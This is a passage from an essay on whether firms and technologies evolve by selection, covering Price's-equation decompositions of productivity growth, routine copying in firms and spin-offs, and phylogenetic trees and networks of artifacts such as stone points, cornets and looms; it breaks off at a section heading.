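Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants in 2017. The treated plants had used 25% of the 38 practices before the trial and 60% at its end, but now used 46%. They had dropped almost 17% of the 38 practices, equal to about half of what they had gained, but had also added a few, so the net loss was 40% of the gain. Plants that got only the advice had gone from using 28% of the practices to 40%, then fell back to 32%. The researchers and consultants had expected steeper declines.

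More than half of the practices lost in the treated plants were dropped after a new plant manager arrived. Some of the routine had evidently stayed with the previous manager and not become part of the organisation's memory. Plants also dropped practices when directors had less time or decided that a practice wasn't worth the trouble. Written procedures on the wall and daily meetings about defects were among the first to go. No plant gave up recording defects by type, disposing of old stock or doing preventive maintenance once it had started. These practices had quickly improved quality and stock levels. Practices that were already common in the industry before the trial also lasted better than unusual ones.

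Directors of the treated firms copied practices to their other plants, where the consultants had not worked. By 2017 these plants used 47% of the practices, almost the same share as the treated plants. The control firms' plants, a short drive away in the same industry, used about a third. This is heredity in Lewontin's sense, since the copies resembled their source more than they resembled the rest of the population. But Bloom and colleagues found no control firm that said it had learned from a treated one, though some copied practices from firms outside the study.

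The sample is small, and family-owned weaving firms may guard their methods unusually closely. But by the researchers' estimate, the treated firms still had higher output per worker in 2017, so their rivals had something to gain by copying them. Evolutionary theories that rely on firms imitating each other require imitation to work better than it did here.

### What it costs to copy exactly

The chip maker Intel has a policy called "copy exactly". According to MIT Sloan Management Review, it extends to using the same paint on the walls of every chip plant to minimize manufacturing defects. The policy can make sense even if nobody believes the paint matters, because when a company doesn't know which details affect defects, copying them all may cost less than finding out.

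D'Adderio spent three years studying an electronics company that used Intel's approach to move production of a large computer server from a US site to a newly acquired British one, at a cost of $30 million. She attended about 120 meetings and held 36 in-depth interviews, plus a further series with the American team. Managers told the British engineers that if the Americans used red screwdrivers, they must use red screwdrivers too. The company was strict because two sites had let their processes diverge after an earlier transfer. Product quality had suffered, and the company had closed the receiving site.

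A shared database described each production step. Staff had to report any difference between the sites, explain it and get approval to keep it. They listed ninety differences to remove by changing one site or both, so the template changed too. A joint committee named "Failure Is Not An Option" met in person every quarter and held weekly conference calls. Even so, the procedures left gaps that people filled in their own way.

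A major drawback of faithful copying was that the company postponed improvements. The British site already followed international quality standards but the American one did not, so the British engineers agreed to downgrade their procedures. They also had to reproduce faults they could see in the product. One manager complained, "Here you are forced not to do best practice."

Once tests showed that the two sites' output was statistically comparable, the company loosened its rules. Engineers could propose changes, and a review board considered how each would affect other departments. The "Failure Is Not An Option" committee disbanded. The company had dealt with the replication dilemma much as the Canadian franchisee had, by copying first and adapting later. Copying first lets staff use the template to find faults while the copy is new, and delays local improvements until they understand what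 they are changing. D'Adderio studied one successful transfer, though, so her evidence cannot show that a looser policy would have failed.

### Heredity that depends on enforcement

Routines can satisfy the heredity condition well inside an organisation that works to copy them faithfully, at least for the parts that researchers can count. But that fidelity depends heavily on inspectors, contracts and committees. Ringov and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Anne Marie Knott, who found that outlets followed a franchise's routines less closely after they left the chain and were no longer monitored. They also cite research on drug manufacturing, which found that adherence to routines declined without monitoring.

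Cells also have machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA, so the need for enforcement does not make routines un-Darwinian. Unlike that machinery, a head office can change the standard it enforces. If it decides that every outlet should sell printer ink, a thousand outlets may change within a month without any of them closing or outgrowing the others. The inspectors who keep copies faithful also make this large-scale change within lineages possible.

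Copying from a template also limits what selection among outlets can achieve. If one outlet adds a service that its customers love, the next outlet to open will still copy the template, so the service won't spread unless headquarters adopts it. *Reproducing Knowledge* suggests that outlets which depart from the template close more often, but those closures remove poor copies without improving the template. A chain that wants to learn from its outlets has to tolerate some departures. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* adds that some deviation is a side effect of local units' attempts to pass knowledge back to the centre, so a chain that eliminated all deviation might lose a source of improvements.

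The chain is therefore a better candidate for selection than the individual outlet. If its template is better than a competitor's, it can open more outlets, and each will have most of what made the first one succeed. Such advantages may not pass as reliably to new firms, because a founder who leaves to start a spin-off takes some of the old routine but no longer has the chain's inspectors.

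## Does competition change industries, or do firms change themselves?

A chain of bakeries can gain ground because its template is better than its rivals', or because head office improves the template and every outlet follows. Either way, the average loaf in the industry gets better. Price's equation separates the two sources of improvement. In terms of market shares, it is:

Δ*z̄* = Σ (*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ) *z*ᵢ + Σ *s*ᵢ′ (*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ)

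Here *z*ᵢ is the productivity of firm *i*, *s*ᵢ is its share of the industry, and a prime marks the later value. The left side is the change in the industry's average productivity. As in the covariance version, the first term is selection, the change that would have occurred if shares had moved but no firm had improved. The second term is within-firm change, which adds up each firm's own improvement, weighted by its new share.

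Suppose two firms each have half the market, with productivity of 10 and 6, so the average is 8. A year later the first has 60% of the market and has improved to 10.5, while the second has 40% and is still at 6. The average is now 8.7. Selection contributed 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4, and within-firm change contributed 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

*Mechanisms of Schumpeterian competition* points out that many productivity studies can be read as applications of this equation. But they divide the total differently. One common method multiplies the first firm's improvement by its old share, which gives 0.25, and reports the remaining 0.05 separately as a "cross term", because it arises only when a firm improves and grows at once. Another uses the average of the old and new values throughout, which gives 0.425 for selection and 0.275 for within-firm change. Selection therefore accounts for 57% of the gain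 with Price's method, 61% with averages, and 64% if the whole cross term counts as selection. In real industries the cross term can be much larger.

### American factories and European firms

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied both methods to census records of American factories from 1977 to 1987. In the average industry, multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, equipment and materials combined) rose by about 10%. With old shares as weights, improvement within factories accounted for 48% of this rise, shifts between surviving factories for −8%, the cross term for 34%, and the replacement of closed factories by new ones for 26%. With the average of old and new shares as weights, improvement within factories accounted for 65%, shifts between surviving factories for 10%, and replacement for 25%.

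Entry and exit contributed about a quarter under either method, but the evidence on selection among survivors depends on where the cross term goes. Under Price's equation, the cross term would count as part of within-factory change, bringing that share to 82%.

Even the sign of the cross term depends on how researchers measure size. When Foster and colleagues studied labour productivity, the cross term was 37% of growth with factories weighted by output and −14% with factories weighted by hours worked. In American steel, for example, the mills that cut jobs became more productive while their share of the industry's labour fell, which lowers the cross term when hours are the weight. The average steelworker was in a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Reporting errors can also distort the cross term. A factory that mistakenly overstates its output one year will look both larger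 and more productive, which inflates the term when output is the weight.

Selection apparently contributes a larger share of productivity growth in downturns than in upturns. Over five-year periods, and with averages as weights, improvement within factories supplied about 50% of multifactor productivity growth in downturns and 80% in upturns.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found even less selection among existing firms. It covered 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 2000 to 2007 (from 2001 for Germany). In the median industry, shifts of employment towards more productive firms accounted for 10% of labour productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. Freer markets evidently did not produce much stronger selection.

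These figures use shares of employment, so a firm that becomes more productive by cutting staff, as the steel mills did, makes selection look weaker. Dosi and colleagues therefore also asked whether productive firms increased their sales faster. In the median industry, productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth. Nearly all of that came from recent changes in a firm's productivity, and hardly any from how productive it was compared with its competitors. Yet competitors differed widely in productivity. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one a standard deviation below.

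If productivity were the fitness in the replicator equation, the more productive firms should have kept gaining market share. Their failure to do so could mean that competition is weak or that productivity is a poor measure of fitness. An efficient bakery may stay small because its owner doesn't want a second shop, while a less efficient one expands because it has a rich backer. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) used Canadian tax records and found that growth in firms' fixed assets first rises with labour productivity and then falls, so the most productive firms do not expand fastest. Competition could select strongly for location or access to credit but only weakly for efficiency.

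Dosi and colleagues left out the entry and exit of firms because they could not tell from their database whether a firm had closed or its records were missing. Their American sample also consisted of publicly listed companies. These limits are serious because decompositions give biased results when researchers treat a sample of firms as the whole population, as Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*.

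### When an exit is not a death

The most recent evidence is from Finland. *Productivity Dynamics of Mergers, Acquisitions and Restructuring* (Kuosmanen, Kuosmanen and Maczulskij, 2026) links the accounts of manufacturing firms to employee records from 2010 to 2022, which show where workers went when a firm disappeared. The paper classes an exit as a merger or reorganisation if at least five workers, and at least three-quarters of the workforce, moved to the same employer. By this test, 465 of 1,994 exits were not real closures, and by a similar test, 410 of 2,020 entries were not new firms.

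Labour productivity in Finnish manufacturing grew by 1.80% a year. Continuing firms that made no acquisitions contributed 1.80 percentage points, genuine entry and exit 0.09, and reallocation between firms 0.12. Acquiring firms and reorganisations together subtracted 0.20. On these figures, productivity grew mainly because firms changed themselves, and competition between firms contributed little.

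The method favours that conclusion somewhat. The figure for continuing firms is the growth of a simple average, in which firms of all sizes count equally, so "reallocation" includes the effect of large firms improving faster than small ones, even if no worker changes jobs. Kuosmanen and colleagues also excluded firms that they observed only once and firms that never had more than five full-time equivalent employees, which removes many failed start-ups. Still, the 0.09 points a year would have to be a large underestimate to be the main source of growth.

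Mergers can also make selection appear to favour less productive firms. In Japan, productive firms tend to be among those that disappear, so exit seems to lower productivity. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, found that mergers of productive firms accounted for nearly half of this effect between 1999 and 2020. The answer for one country may also change over time. They found that improvement within large firms dominated productivity growth through the 2000s, but reallocation has become increasingly important since the 2010s.

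Some economists object to the standard accounting, which counts any move of workers to a more productive firm as an improvement. But a bakery can have high output per worker and still gain nothing from another baker, because its oven is full. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, instead measured whether labour moved to where an extra worker would add more. By this measure, reallocation of labour made a positive contribution in Chile, Colombia and Slovenia, although the standard measure shows a weak or negative one in Chile and Colombia. Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, estimated that the usual methods also mismeasure the contribution of entry and exit, by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years in Slovenian manufacturing.

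### Why replacement matters more in shops

American retailing looks very different from manufacturing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all of its labour productivity growth in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, extended the analysis to 2017, using a newer definition of the sector. They divided growth in labour productivity as follows:

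| Decade | Growth per year | Continuing stores | New stores | Closed stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1997 | 1.8% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 1997–2007 | 3.0% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| 2007–2017 | 1.2% | 43% | 18% | 39% |

Existing companies supplied about four-fifths of the new stores' contribution in the first decade and nine-tenths in the second. The gains from closures came almost entirely from companies that shut down altogether. Independent shops that closed were 29% to 36% less productive than those that survived.

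The change in retail looks different depending on whether we count stores, companies or routines. At the store level, new stores replace old ones. At the company level, chains grow and independents close, with few successful newcomers. At the level of routines, a template spreads as chains copy it into new stores. This may be the best case for Darwinian selection in the productivity literature, because the new stores inherited their methods from successful old ones.

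Shops and factories differ partly because some businesses are easier to convert than others. If only new sites can use a new technology, an industry has to improve through openings and closures, but existing sites that can install it can improve without being replaced. Steelmakers could retool many of their old mills, but the owner of a corner shop can't turn it into a superstore without moving.

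How much entry seems to matter also depends on the interval over which a study measures change. In the American manufacturing studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, factories that opened within the past year had only 1% of employment, while those that opened within the past ten years had 26%. A study of annual changes will therefore find that entry matters little, even in an industry where factories opened in the past decade employ a quarter of the workers.

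*Mechanisms of Schumpeterian competition* reports that growth driven by new firms is more typical of services than of manufacturing in Denmark, Sweden and the United States. In Finnish private services from 2010 to 2022, however, genuine entry and exit lowered productivity growth by 0.34 percentage points a year. In American retailing, the contribution of new stores shrank once the chains had spread across the country. Replacement seems to matter most while a better kind of business is still expanding into places that lack it.

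### Inert firms and adaptable ones

Organisational ecologists expect the replacement of firms to matter in industries generally. Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that people prefer to deal with organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organisation becomes reliable by doing things the same way every day, which also makes it hard to change. Selection therefore favours organisations with this resistance to change, which Hannan and Freeman called structural inertia. A bakery can easily raise its prices, but if it tries to become a restaurant, it may fail before it learns how to run one.

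Theorists of business strategy put more weight on adaptation. They study how managers notice a change in the market and reshape the firm to meet it. The productivity figures aren't a fair test between this view and Hannan and Freeman's, although they seem to support adaptation. Hannan and Freeman were writing about inertia in an organisation's core features, such as its purpose and basic technology. A bakery that buys a faster mixer becomes more productive without changing any of these, so improvements within firms can account for a large share of productivity growth even when core features change little.

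In *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, Hodgson argues that selection and adaptation are always both present. Competition can select among established firms only because small firms grew into them, and even growing from one person to three or four requires a new division of labour. Some firms also have routines for changing their other routines. In scenario planning, for instance, managers regularly work through several possible futures and decide how the firm would respond. If firms with such routines survive more often, selection makes the industry more adaptable, but the improvements that follow count as within-firm change in Price's equation.

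Competition can also force firms to change. During the 1970s and 1980s, new mini-mills took business from the larger, older integrated steelworks, many of which responded by retooling and cutting jobs. The decomposition counts the resulting gains as improvement within firms, so a large within-firm share does not mean the firms would have improved without rivals.

### Spin-offs as offspring

Price's equation assigns every later member of a population to an earlier one, so applying it requires knowing where new firms came from. Suppose firms A and B each have half the market, with productivity of 10 and 6. B closes, and a new firm with productivity of 9 takes over its half. The average rises from 8 to 9.5. If the founder came from A, the new firm is A's offspring, and A's line has taken the whole market. Selection then contributes +2, and the imperfect copy subtracts 0.5. If the founder came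 from B, neither line has gained share, and the entire 1.5 is change within B's line. If the founder came from outside the industry, the new firm has no ancestor in the population, and the equation needs an extra term. Under the standard methods, entry and exit contribute 1.5 in all three cases.

Genealogies of real industries are rare, but the economist Steven Klepper compiled one for American carmakers. He traced the origins of 725 firms that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966 and found that 145 were spin-offs, founded by people who had worked for other carmakers. Leading firms such as Olds produced more spin-offs than others, and those spin-offs tended to last longer. Successful firms thus tended to have successful spin-offs, as they did among the German laser makers. But four-fifths of the entrants had no parent in the industry, so descent from earlier carmakers can explain only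 part of the industry's history.

As with the laser makers, the spin-offs' success does not prove that founders copied routines, since leading firms may have attracted more capable people. Former employees of these firms may also have found it easier to get loans and suppliers, and many stayed around Detroit, where they could hire experienced workers.

The sociologist Damon Phillips found similar family ties among Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996. In his 2002 study, new firms were more likely to survive when their founders brought more resources and routines from the old firm, and especially when the founders had been senior there. The old firm's chances got worse. Its decline is hard to explain by inheritance alone, because copying a routine leaves the original intact. A partner who leaves with her clients would strengthen the new firm and weaken the old one even if she ran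 her office completely differently. But a routine depends on the people who carry it out, so losing a senior lawyer might damage the old firm's routine as well as its income.

A later study by Phillips is better evidence of heredity because it compared how firms worked, not merely how long they lasted. Founders who came from firms with women in leading positions were more likely to promote women in their own, though they may have favored doing so before they joined the old firm. Hodgson adds that, according to case studies, spin-offs often copy routines more faithfully than established rivals do. The weaving firms near Mumbai loosely fit this pattern, since their improved practices spread to sister plants but not to competitors.

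### What would settle the question for one industry

Productivity totals alone cannot answer this question, because firms can raise their productivity in many ways. Researchers could learn more by following one important practice through an industry for a decade or more, with records of every firm that used it and of who founded or bought each firm. In American steel, the practice might be the use of mini-mills. Researchers could then see how much of its spread came from the growth of firms that already used it, spin-offs of those firms, older steelmakers that switched, and newcomers with no background in the industry.

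If growth and spin-offs accounted for most of the spread, however researchers treated the cross term, selection changed the industry. If older steelmakers that switched accounted for most of it, the firms changed themselves. Competition still prompted the change if they switched only after losing customers to mini-mills. If the firms that switched survived at least as well as similar firms that did not, Hannan and Freeman would be wrong about that industry.

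## Do technologies have family trees?

We can use Price's equation to count a new firm as the descendant of an old one only if we know where its founder came from. Records of descent are usually worse for technologies, because few makers wrote down what they copied. Archaeologists can often put old tools in order of age, but O'Brien, Buchanan and Eren (2016) point out in *Clovis Colonization of Eastern North America* that archaeologists often also want to know which form produced another.

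To find out whether technologies have family trees, many archaeologists use cladistics, a method biologists developed to work out how species are related. It infers descent from shared features and produces a tree in which each design has one parent, so researchers can count a design's descendants and compare the number with its rivals'. But if designs take their parts from many older ones, as Arthur's account of invention by combination implies, lines of descent merge and there may be no definite set of descendants to count.

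### From features to a tree

Suppose a historian finds eight kinds of bread oven but no record of who copied whom. She lists features that vary, such as the shape of the roof and whether the oven has a steam valve, and writes each oven as a row of numbers. She then picks an outgroup, a related object from outside the group, to judge which version of each feature came first. If her outgroup is an old clay oven with no steam valve, the valve is probably the newer version. Only newer features that ovens share count as evidence that they are closely related. Doors don't count, because all eight ovens have them and could have kept them from a distant ancestor.

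A computer program then looks for the tree that accounts for the features with the fewest changes. There are 135,135 possible trees for eight ovens and nearly 200 quadrillion for seventeen, so for larger groups programs search only some of the possible trees. They will produce a tree from any data, even random numbers, so the historian still has to check how well the best tree fits the data.

Suppose three of the eight ovens have steam valves. If those three share an ancestor that had one, the valve needed to arise only once, so the minimum number of changes, *m*, is 1. If all eight ovens were equally closely related, it would have had to arise three times, so the maximum, *g*, is 3. On the tree that the program chose, two of the ovens are neighbours and the third is on a distant branch, so the actual number, *s*, is 2. Researchers use two measures of fit:

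Consistency index = *m*/*s* = 1/2 = 0.5

Retention index = (*g* − *s*)/(*g* − *m*) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5

For a whole tree, they add up *m*, *s* and *g* over all the features before dividing. Both indices equal 1 if every new feature arose only once. The indices can differ widely when many objects share a feature. If twenty ovens out of fifty had valves and the tree still needed only two changes, the consistency index would stay at 0.5, but the retention index would be 18/19, or about 0.95, because the tree would avoid 18 of the 19 changes that any tree could avoid.

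### Stone points, lizards and baskets

In 2001 O'Brien and two other archaeologists built a tree of stone projectile points from the southeastern United States, made more than 10,000 years ago. *A Non-Phylogenetic Conceptual Network Architecture for Organizing Classes of Material Artifacts* (Gabora, Leijnen and colleagues, 2011) describes their method. The archaeologists coded the points on eight features, each with two to six versions. One feature was fluting, a groove made by striking a long flake from the base. Points that matched on all eight features formed a class. The tree had one of the 17 classes at its root and the other 16 on successive branches.

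Its retention index was 0.70, which can be judged against the scores for trees of real species. Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, compared 21 cultural data sets, including the points, with 21 biological ones to test the claim that trade and imitation have always blended cultures too much for trees to describe them. If that were true, trees should fit cultural data worse than they fit data on species, which do branch. But the average retention index was 0.59 for the cultural data and 0.61 for the biological data, a difference that was not statistically significant.

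This is good evidence against the claim that blending always dominates, but weaker evidence that any particular cultural tree is right, partly because the biological average combines two very different groups. The eleven data sets on anatomy and behaviour average 0.69, while the ten on DNA average 0.51. DNA has only four letters, so the same letter can easily arise twice by mutation, which lowers the score even if no lineage has borrowed anything. Artifacts are more like anatomy, since researchers code both by looking at them, and the cultural trees fit somewhat worse than the trees for anatomy and behaviour, though with so few data sets the gap could still be chance. Many of the cultural data sets also concern things like food taboos and puberty rites, and none concerns industrial products.

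Two of the cases show that the index is a poor guide to borrowing. Californian Indian baskets scored 0.71, among the highest of the cultural data sets. Yet detailed research had found that the baskets resembled those of nearby groups, whatever language the groups spoke, which suggests blending. Turkmen carpets scored only 0.44, though a detailed study had found that branching was the main process there. Neighbours who copy a whole bundle of habits from one another can look like one family, which raises the score, while weavers who independently invent the same simple motif lower it.

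Collard and colleagues concluded that researchers must work out case by case whether a tree is the right model. The best way is to use artifacts whose history is known from other evidence.

### The cornet's known history

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge spent decades collecting cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets, and studying their history. *Cornets* (2013), a blog post about phylogenetic networks, explains why he gave up drawing them as a tree. His first attempt, which covered 36 instruments and 17 features, looked like a bush. New kinds of cornet had appeared in bursts, and the same features turned up on many branches.

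Eldredge attributed this to horizontal transfer. Once one maker introduced an improvement, others could immediately add it to their own cornets, even to older models. A method that assumes only branching must either treat each adoption as a separate invention or put the improved cornets on one branch, as if they had inherited the improvement from a common ancestor. Eldredge concluded that most programs biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary history are unsuitable for manufactured objects.

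In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They built a tree, used a second program to suggest links between its branches, and dropped any link that no feature supported in the trees with the fewest changes. *Cornets* questions whether anyone else could repeat this procedure. That is a serious problem because a network has more lines than a tree and can always fit the data at least as well, so a researcher needs a clear rule for when to stop adding lines.

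The tree failed, but Gabora and colleagues note that Tëmkin and Eldredge's data include well-documented series of intermediate cornet models, spaced out in time, that look like real lines of descent. Cornet makers modified earlier cornets and also copied their competitors, and a tree can show only the first.

### Revivals, coincidences and convenient measurements

Makers can also bring back a feature that everyone had abandoned. Species rarely recover a complex organ once they have lost it, but a baker can build a brick oven from a plan drawn in 1850. A program that grouped ovens only by their features would put hers with the nineteenth-century ones, as if people had never stopped building them. This problem may be common, since old technology codes seldom drop out of use in US patents.

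Convergence, in which unrelated makers arrive at similar solutions, can lead researchers to make the opposite error and infer a family where none existed. O'Brien (2018), in *Setting the Stage*, gives the example of Clovis points, which people in North America began to make about 13,400 years ago and which resemble the much older Solutrean points of western Europe. O'Brien finds overwhelming archaeological and genetic evidence that the people who colonised North America came from Asia. Some archaeologists have suggested that they came from western Europe, in which case the likeness between the points could be inherited.

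Organisms converge too, but Gabora and colleagues argue that convergence is less of a problem for their family trees. An animal has to move, digest and reproduce, so biologists who are misled by one feature can correct the error with others. Most artifacts have one job, so they allow less of this correction. This is a fair objection to trees of stone points, which have few features and strong constraints on their shape. It is weaker for artifacts like looms, whose many parts do different jobs.

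Researchers can also choose the wrong features. The archaeologist Alex Bentley suggested to Gabora and colleagues that researchers were choosing the features that are easiest to analyse rather than those a teacher was most likely to pass on to an apprentice. For instance, a curved base is easy to measure, but the apprentice may have learned a way of holding and striking the stone. Newer methods leave less to the analyst's discretion. Matzig and colleagues (2024), in *A macroevolutionary analysis of European Late Upper Palaeolithic stone tool shape*, analysed the shapes of points as continuous measurements instead of sorting them into categories. But even an exact outline doesn't record what the maker was taught. For example, a hunter who resharpens a blunt point changes its outline without changing how anyone makes points.

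Modern products make the problem worse. In *Innovation as Evolution*, Khanafiah and Situngkir coded 66 Nokia phones on 84 yes-or-no features, such as whether a phone had an infrared port, and built family trees from the results. The branches did not match the order of the phones' serial numbers and release dates, which they took as a sign that innovation was largely random. A simpler explanation is that Nokia could put the same new part into many phones at once and leave it out of the cheap ones. Two phones may then have shared features because they were meant for the same buyers, rather than because they had a common ancestor.

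### What networks add

The simplest alternative to a tree links each object to the others it most resembles. The archaeologist Carl Lipo did this with O'Brien's points. The method doesn't require assuming whether two classes are alike because one line split or because people borrowed. It also shows ties, so a class that differs from its three closest matches by the same number of features gets three links. But the links have no direction unless the researcher adds dates, and when two classes differ by more than one feature, the order of the changes is unclear. A point coded 111, for example, could have become 122 by way of 112 or 121.

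Gabora and colleagues extended Lipo's method by asking an expert what each point was for. Their program measures the distance between two points by counting the features on which they differ, then adds to that distance if their uses differ. A point that is equally similar to a knife and a spear tip is therefore placed closer to the spear tip if people threw it. In every test with at least ten points, adding this information changed at least one link. One Calf Creek point moved from one neighbour to another of the same type. Gabora and colleagues present this as a correction but offer no independent evidence that the second neighbour was the closer relative, and they say they had not yet tested the method thoroughly.

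They also want networks to include relationships between ideas. They give the stoplight two ancestors, the streetlight and the car, because without cars nobody would have wanted stoplights. A historian should mention both, but only the knowledge of how to build outdoor lights, which came from the streetlight, clearly shaped the stoplight's design. The car created the need for a stoplight and contributed little or nothing to how it was built. If needs count as parents, the network becomes a record of everything that influenced an invention, which is much broader than heredity.

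The method worked better on the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument played by Baltic, Finnic and Slavic peoples. Tëmkin and Eldredge had drawn a tree of psalteries, but it didn't show which of the three groups' instruments were closest to the oldest surviving ones, from medieval Novgorod in Russia. *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History* (Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora, 2012) then compared 15 psalteries, two of them from Novgorod, on 80 physical features and 20 symbolic ones, such as those with ritual meaning.

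When Veloz and colleagues compared only the physical features, most of the instruments grouped by language family, and the Baltic ones were linked to Estonian ones. When they compared only the symbolic features, the groups were less distinct, and the Baltic instruments were linked to Slavic ones. They suggest that masters taught construction to apprentices who spoke their language, while symbols spread between neighbouring peoples as decoration. If that is right, an instrument's construction and symbols have different histories, and a single tree would misrepresent one of them.

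The ancestry of the Novgorod instruments remains uncertain. Their closest relatives were Baltic when all the features counted equally, but Finnic when the symbolic features had 75% of the weight. Veloz and colleagues find the second result intriguing because many Finnic people lived in medieval Novgorod. But nothing in the data justifies giving symbols that much weight, so the result is better seen as a hypothesis to test with other evidence. Veloz and colleagues also say that their graph shows similarity and is not a family tree.

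Researchers don't have to guess ancestry from similarity when makers say what they borrowed, as designers of programming languages often have and some developers of AI models do. C++, for example, took most of its syntax from C and its way of organising programs into classes from Simula. In 2015 Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé used such connections to reconstruct the history of programming languages. They recovered the main families, but found that borrowing between families was widespread and that new languages often combined parts of several earlier ones. New languages also appeared in bursts, as new kinds of cornet had.

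Even documented influences are incomplete, since designers may forget a source or prefer to name a respectable one. Another option is to track people. *A New Method for Reconstructing Cultural Evolution Applied to Electronic Music* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2021) describes how to find communities of artists and trace how they split and merge over time, an approach that allows for influence between lineages from the start. Historians of technology could do something similar with engineers who changed employers.

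### Which artifacts give trees

The psaltery example suggests that the shape of a history depends on how people learn. The clearest support comes from *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, in which Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025) compared looms and languages among the Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia. They coded 29 looms on 216 features and about 100 languages on their words for 90 basic concepts. They used a Bayesian method rather than looking for the one tree with the fewest changes. The method samples many trees according to how probable each is, given the data and the assumptions, and they kept the groupings that appeared in at least half of the sampled trees.

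Speakers of closely related languages tended to use similar looms, although the oldest branches of the loom and language trees differed. Looms changed in bursts separated by long pauses, while languages changed more smoothly. Weavers usually learn to use a loom from their mother or aunt, so looms pass down through families much as languages do, but designs and colours circulate among neighbouring peoples at markets and festivals. Some looms have a system for recording patterns that a weaver can detach and move to another loom. Buckley and colleagues marked these features separately because they might have their own history.

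So a tree is the better model for things that people spend years learning to make from a relative or master, while outsiders see little of the work. This learning passes on many features together. Loom frames and psaltery bodies fit this model, and early stone points probably do too. A network is the better model for things that makers can buy, take apart and copy, especially if a part of one design also works in another. These include cornets, mobile phones, programming languages and most other industrial products.

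Age alone is a poor guide to whether a technology's history is tree-like. The Californian baskets were traditional crafts, but their makers evidently learned a good deal from neighbours who spoke other languages. Gray, Greenhill and Ross point out that biological evolution, too, is often far from a tree. Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, mentions three samples of the bacterium *E. coli* that shared fewer than 40% of their genes, partly because of horizontal transfer.

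### Descent without selection

If a tree fits well, and borrowing and convergence can't explain the fit, then people passed features on with some fidelity. That satisfies the heredity condition for evolution by natural selection, but it does not show that selection shaped the features.

Suppose four villages of potters never meet, and each generation copies its parents' pots with a few accidental changes in the decoration. When a village grows too large, some families leave and start another. After several centuries the pots will form an almost perfect family tree, even if nobody ever preferred one pattern to another, so that all the change came from drift.

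Selection can distort a family tree by pushing unrelated makers towards the same solution, so Lipo's method uses only features whose different versions work equally well. Features that selection hasn't affected are the best for reconstructing descent. A tree is therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to fit well without strong selection.

*Phylogenetic and morphometric analyses of Eastern fluted-point forms*, a dissertation at the University of Missouri, used cladistics to look for heredity among early stone points from across eastern North America. It found that their shape had changed more or less at random from place to place, with little evidence of strong selection. *Environment-induced changes in selective constraints on social learning* considers drift as one possible explanation for why early American points were more varied in the east than in the west. In that case, small groups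 that split off and lost touch would each have started with a different sample of designs.

Fluting itself is a better candidate for selection, but the evidence for this does not come from a tree. In *Setting the Stage*, O'Brien cites experiments suggesting that the thinner base of a fluted point absorbs shock, making the point less likely to break. Fluting also spread over much of the continent. But archaeologists would still need to know whether hunters copied fluting because it worked or because the most admired people in the group made their points that way.

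A tree cannot settle the argument between Darwinians and Gabora either, because both sides accept that artifacts descend from earlier ones with modifications and would expect the same tree. Gabora says that selection explains little about artifacts, because deliberate changes accumulate so fast that they swamp its effects. Once someone has put a handle on a cup, for example, all later cups can have handles. Her conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the best potters could be gaining customers even while all potters were improving their handles.

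To find selection, researchers need to know which designs survived, as well as how designs descended from one another. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied survival without building a family tree. They adapted a method for studying fossil species and applied it to the dates when manufacturers introduced and dropped American car and truck models between 1896 and 2014. The data covered 3,575 models, according to *Does Competition Drive Innovation?*, an article from the engineering society ASME.

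Gjesfjeld and colleagues found that the rates at which car models appeared and disappeared had both fallen about fourfold. Over the last thirty years of the period, more models disappeared than appeared. Competition between models explained the changes better than oil prices or the size of the economy did. A count of the models on sale would have missed much of this. The total falls by two whether manufacturers launch 40 models a year and drop 42 or launch 10 and drop 12, but in the first case they replace four times as many.

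These results show that car models compete, but not which features helped them to last. The births and deaths are also those of model names, and a manufacturer can redesign a car completely and keep its name, or change the name and little else. To show that selection favoured a particular feature, such as front-wheel drive, researchers would have to trace that feature from model to model, as they would trace mini-mills through the steel industry.

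## Do technologies change in cycles?

Cornets, looms and programming languages all changed in bursts separated by quieter periods. Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, argued that such bursts are part of a regular cycle. A breakthrough, or discontinuity, starts an "era of ferment" in which versions of the new technology compete with one another and with the old one. The era ends when most producers settle on one architecture, the dominant design. They then improve it in small steps until another discontinuity restarts the cycle. Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf (2012) describe the pattern as punctuated equilibrium, a term that Eldredge, the cornet collector, helped coin for species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly.

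The cycle appears to be a form of selection, because the era of ferment produces variants and buyers settle on one. But a design can also win through lock-in, when an early lead makes it more attractive to the next buyer regardless of its merits.

### Cement, glass and minicomputers

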